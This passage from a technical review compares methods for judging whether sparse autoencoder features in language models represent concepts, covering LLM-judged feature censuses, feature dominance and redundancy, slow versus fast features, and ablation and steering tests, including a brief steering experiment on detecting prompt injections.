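
Wang and colleagues did this in a census of features from layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each dictionary had 65,536 features and had trained on the same billion tokens. They drew 1,000 features at random from each one and kept all of them in the count, including those that nobody could explain. For each feature, the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash read ten passages from different documents that strongly activated it, without knowing which dictionary it came from. The judge then assigned one of three levels:

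- Level 0: no reusable rule covers at least six of the passages.
- Level 1: a single surface rule explains at least eight. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation and local syntax.
- Level 2: one coherent concept, either a meaning or a function in the text, is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed if it reached level 2 and no surface rule was sufficient by itself. Most features failed in both dictionaries, but 34.8 per cent passed in Mean-Chunk, compared with 17.2 per cent in BatchTopK. With 1,000 features per dictionary, the 95 per cent intervals are about 32 to 38 per cent and 15 to 20 per cent, so sampling error cannot explain the gap.

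The design may exaggerate the gap. The judge did not see activation values, which would show where in a passage a feature fires. Without them, a feature for one word in a long passage is hard to recognise, whether it represents a meaning or a spelling. A chunk-level feature is easier to recognise because it responds to the passage as a whole. The pass mark is also lenient, as up to four of the ten passages can be unrelated to the concept. Human ratings of a few hundred features, with the firing positions marked, would show how much the design affects the gap.

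The Temporal SAE's pass rate of 16.8 per cent is surprising, since Bhalla and colleagues found that Temporal SAEs recovered topic better than BatchTopK ones. Temporal training mainly changes the high-level fifth of the dictionary, which makes up only about 200 of the randomly sampled features. The census doesn't report their pass rate separately, but if the other 800 passed at BatchTopK's rate, only about 15 per cent of the high-level features passed. The Temporal SAE was also retrained for a different language model, so this result doesn't overturn the earlier probe results. It does show that an SAE can recover topic better without having more features that a judge recognises as concepts.

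### Features that contribute most

Dictionary-wide averages give every feature equal weight, although some contribute much more to the reconstruction than others. Zhang and Wang define a feature's dominance on a token as its share of the total activity:

$$\rho_{t,i} = \frac{|z_{t,i}|}{\sum_j |z_{t,j}|} .$$

They averaged this share over tokens and divided each dictionary's features into four equal groups, from most to least dominant. Their tests covered more than 600 SAEs and 28,000 features. In half of the SAEs, the ten features that fired most often supplied at least 7.8 per cent of the activity on an average token.

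This work is part of a wider proposal about what a dictionary should be. Zhang and Wang want features to act as "atomic interpretable units", basic coordinates that explanations of the model can use without breaking them down further. Ideally, features and concepts match one to one. The features should also cover all the concepts, each feature should fire on some inputs, and only a few should be active at a time. Separated labels are at best evidence about coverage, because a label can separate well even when its feature also represents something else or has several near-copies.

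To test whether a feature represents one concept, they gave the judge a description and three texts on which the feature had low, medium and high values. The judge had to rank the texts by the feature's value, which a random guess gets right 17 per cent of the time. The scores below are the percentages of correct rankings for six of the seven SAE designs.

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant minus all the others |
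|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 |

Across all SAEs, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8 per cent and the rest scored 64.1. The average gap was small, and 35 per cent of individual SAEs did not show it. The gap was larger for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, the standard baselines in the three-label test. For JumpReLU and Gated SAEs, the differences were not statistically significant.

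A low ordering score could reflect a poor description rather than a feature that mixes concepts. Zhang and Wang therefore repeated part of the test with longer instructions, with features matched for how often they fire, and with every combination of two describing models and two judges on six SAEs. The average gap remained. They also tested 210 SAEs in a synthetic setting with known concepts, which needs no judge, and measured whether each feature fired within a single concept. This is a form of precision, since it doesn't penalise a feature for missing part of the concept. Dominant features also did worse on this measure.

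Dominant features were also more redundant. Those in the most dominant quarter typically had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active feature, where two features count as near-duplicates if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Features with large values tend to strongly influence distances, so the clusters in a plot may depend most on features that are harder to describe than the rest of the dictionary.

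### When the measures disagree

The slowest features in Persistent SAEs separated subjects best in the earlier tests, but slow features received lower autointerpretation scores than fast ones. Luo and colleagues report scores of 0.79 for slow features and 0.89 for fast ones in Gemma-2-2B, and 0.84 and 0.93 in Pythia-160m.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between features that persist over a passage and scoring that focuses on single tokens. Suppose a slow feature fires only in passages about cosmology, on one token in five, scattered throughout. "Cosmology" describes the passages well, but a judge that uses it to predict firing on each token will answer "yes" throughout each passage and be wrong four times out of five. This problem does not arise for a feature that fires on the string "function", because its description identifies the individual tokens.

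The lower score is therefore not proof that slow features are unclear, but they could still be, because features that mix several subjects would also score badly. The two results also concern different quantities, since the judge's score used the values before accumulation and the subject tests used the accumulated state. Scoring fast and slow features on both tokens and whole passages would show how much of the gap comes from the method. Some slow features already do well under the token-based method, including one for Banach spaces, a topic in mathematics, which scored 1.00.

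Slow and fast features also fire on different kinds of word. Luo and colleagues ranked features by speed, divided them into five equal groups, and compared how often each group fired on a category of token with how common that category was:

$$U_{q,c} = \frac{P(\text{category } c \mid \text{a feature in group } q \text{ fires})}{P(\text{category } c)} .$$

If 10 per cent of tokens are punctuation marks but 20 per cent of a group's firings fall on them, $U$ is 2. Faster features fired relatively often on nouns, and slower ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Slow features would look syntactic if judged only by where they fire, even though their states carry information about the subject. This may be because language models gather context at punctuation and conjunctions, as other studies cited in the paper suggest.

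The position where a feature fires is not enough to determine what it encodes. A feature that fires only on commas in cosmology texts has perfect precision for both "comma" and "cosmology", and a researcher who checks only one label will misdescribe it. Computing precision for every available label and combination of labels avoids this mistake.

Concept ratings and clusters can disagree in the same way. Wang and colleagues also computed distances between 2,048 research papers from eight scientific fields, using the same kinds of dictionary as in the census.

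| Dictionary | Features that passed the census | Silhouette score for field | Share of near neighbours in the same field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | 34.8% | 0.068 | 0.666 |
| BatchTopK | 17.2% | 0.086 | 0.667 |
| Temporal | 16.8% | 0.102 | 0.678 |

The dictionary with the most concept features had the lowest silhouette score for separating the fields. These results are compatible because the census counts every sampled feature equally and many concepts are unrelated to scientific fields, while the distances used in the silhouette score depend mainly on the features that vary most. Neither result can therefore substitute for the other.

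### Changing a feature and observing the model

Most of the checks so far concern when a feature fires, and shuffling the decoder directions left Chanin's probe scores unchanged. Causal tests examine those directions. Researchers can ablate a feature, which means removing its contribution from the activation, or steer with it by adding its direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \gamma\,\frac{\mathbf{d}_f}{\|\mathbf{d}_f\|_2} .$$

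Here $\mathbf{d}_f$ is the decoder direction of feature $f$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. The language model then continues from the altered activation.

The change has to be specific to the label. Suppose removing a biology feature lowers the model's scores for biology words by 0.50 on average. If scores for history words fall by 0.45, most of the effect is general damage. If they fall by 0.05, the feature's link to biology is much more convincing. A second control is to repeat the intervention with an unrelated direction of the same length.

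In ablations by Cho and colleagues, such effects could be small even when the label was nearly certain. Removing a single-token feature changed the model's score for its word by more than 0.1 in 58 per cent of cases for numbers but only 13 per cent for content nouns. A change of 0.1 alters the word's odds by about 10 per cent. The results also depended on the dictionary. With LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time. A weak effect therefore doesn't prove that a description is wrong, because other features or later layers may supply the same information.

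Bhalla and colleagues compared the Temporal SAE with other dictionaries by steering with 30 features at various strengths. Llama-3.3-70B graded whether the resulting text contained the intended concept and whether it was coherent, and the researchers checked the grading by hand. The Temporal SAE's high-level features offered a better trade-off between steering success and coherence than the baselines, including the best SAE for the same model on Neuronpedia, and they worked over a wider range of strengths. At high strengths, features from the other dictionaries often made the model repeat a single word.

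This shows that some high-level features have directions that push the model towards a describable meaning. The three-label test could not show that, and neither can clusters or probes. But the comparison covers 30 of about 3,200 high-level features, and the grader looked for each feature's own concept rather than for the topic, context and syntax labels.

The steering method may also favour slow features. It usually adds the direction at every token, and Bhalla and colleagues note that this resembles the normal behaviour of features trained to stay active throughout a passage. A feature for one word is normally active only occasionally, so adding it at every token could cause repetition even if the feature has a clear meaning. Steering such features only at suitable positions would make the comparison fairer.

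Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 features per dictionary, and Mean-Chunk did best. They combined the judge's rating of the concept, $C$, with its rating of coherence, $H$, both from 0 to 100:

$$s = C\left(0.7 + 0.3\,\frac{H}{100}\right) .$$

An unchanged text scores 50, while unusable text that is unmistakably about the concept scores 70, so steering that ruins the output can score higher than steering that does nothing. Each feature's score is also the best over at least five steering strengths. If the ratings of ineffective steering varied randomly around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the best of five would average about 56. Applying the same procedure to random directions would measure the real baseline. Separate results for success and coherence, as in the Temporal SAE comparison, are easier to interpret.

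Causal tests can also apply to groups of features. Luo and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B whether the record of an AI agent's work contained a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in text the agent reads. They combined the directions of 128 slow features, weighted by a probe for injections, and added or subtracted this combined direction at the end of the question. This shifted the model's preference between "yes" and "no" more consistently than directions built from fast features or from other SAEs, even 350 tokens after the injection. The test provides evidence about the combined direction but doesn't show that any one of the 128 features means "injection".

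A steering test can use the original labels. Researchers would use one set of documents to find the most precise feature for each topic, steer neutral prompts with that feature, and have a separate classifier assign a topic to each output. If the biology feature raises the share of biology texts and leaves the balance among the other topics unchanged, then both when it fires and how it affects the output support calling it a biology feature. For syntax, they could measure whether steering with a plural-subject feature makes "were" more likely than "was" without changing the model's predictions about subject matter.
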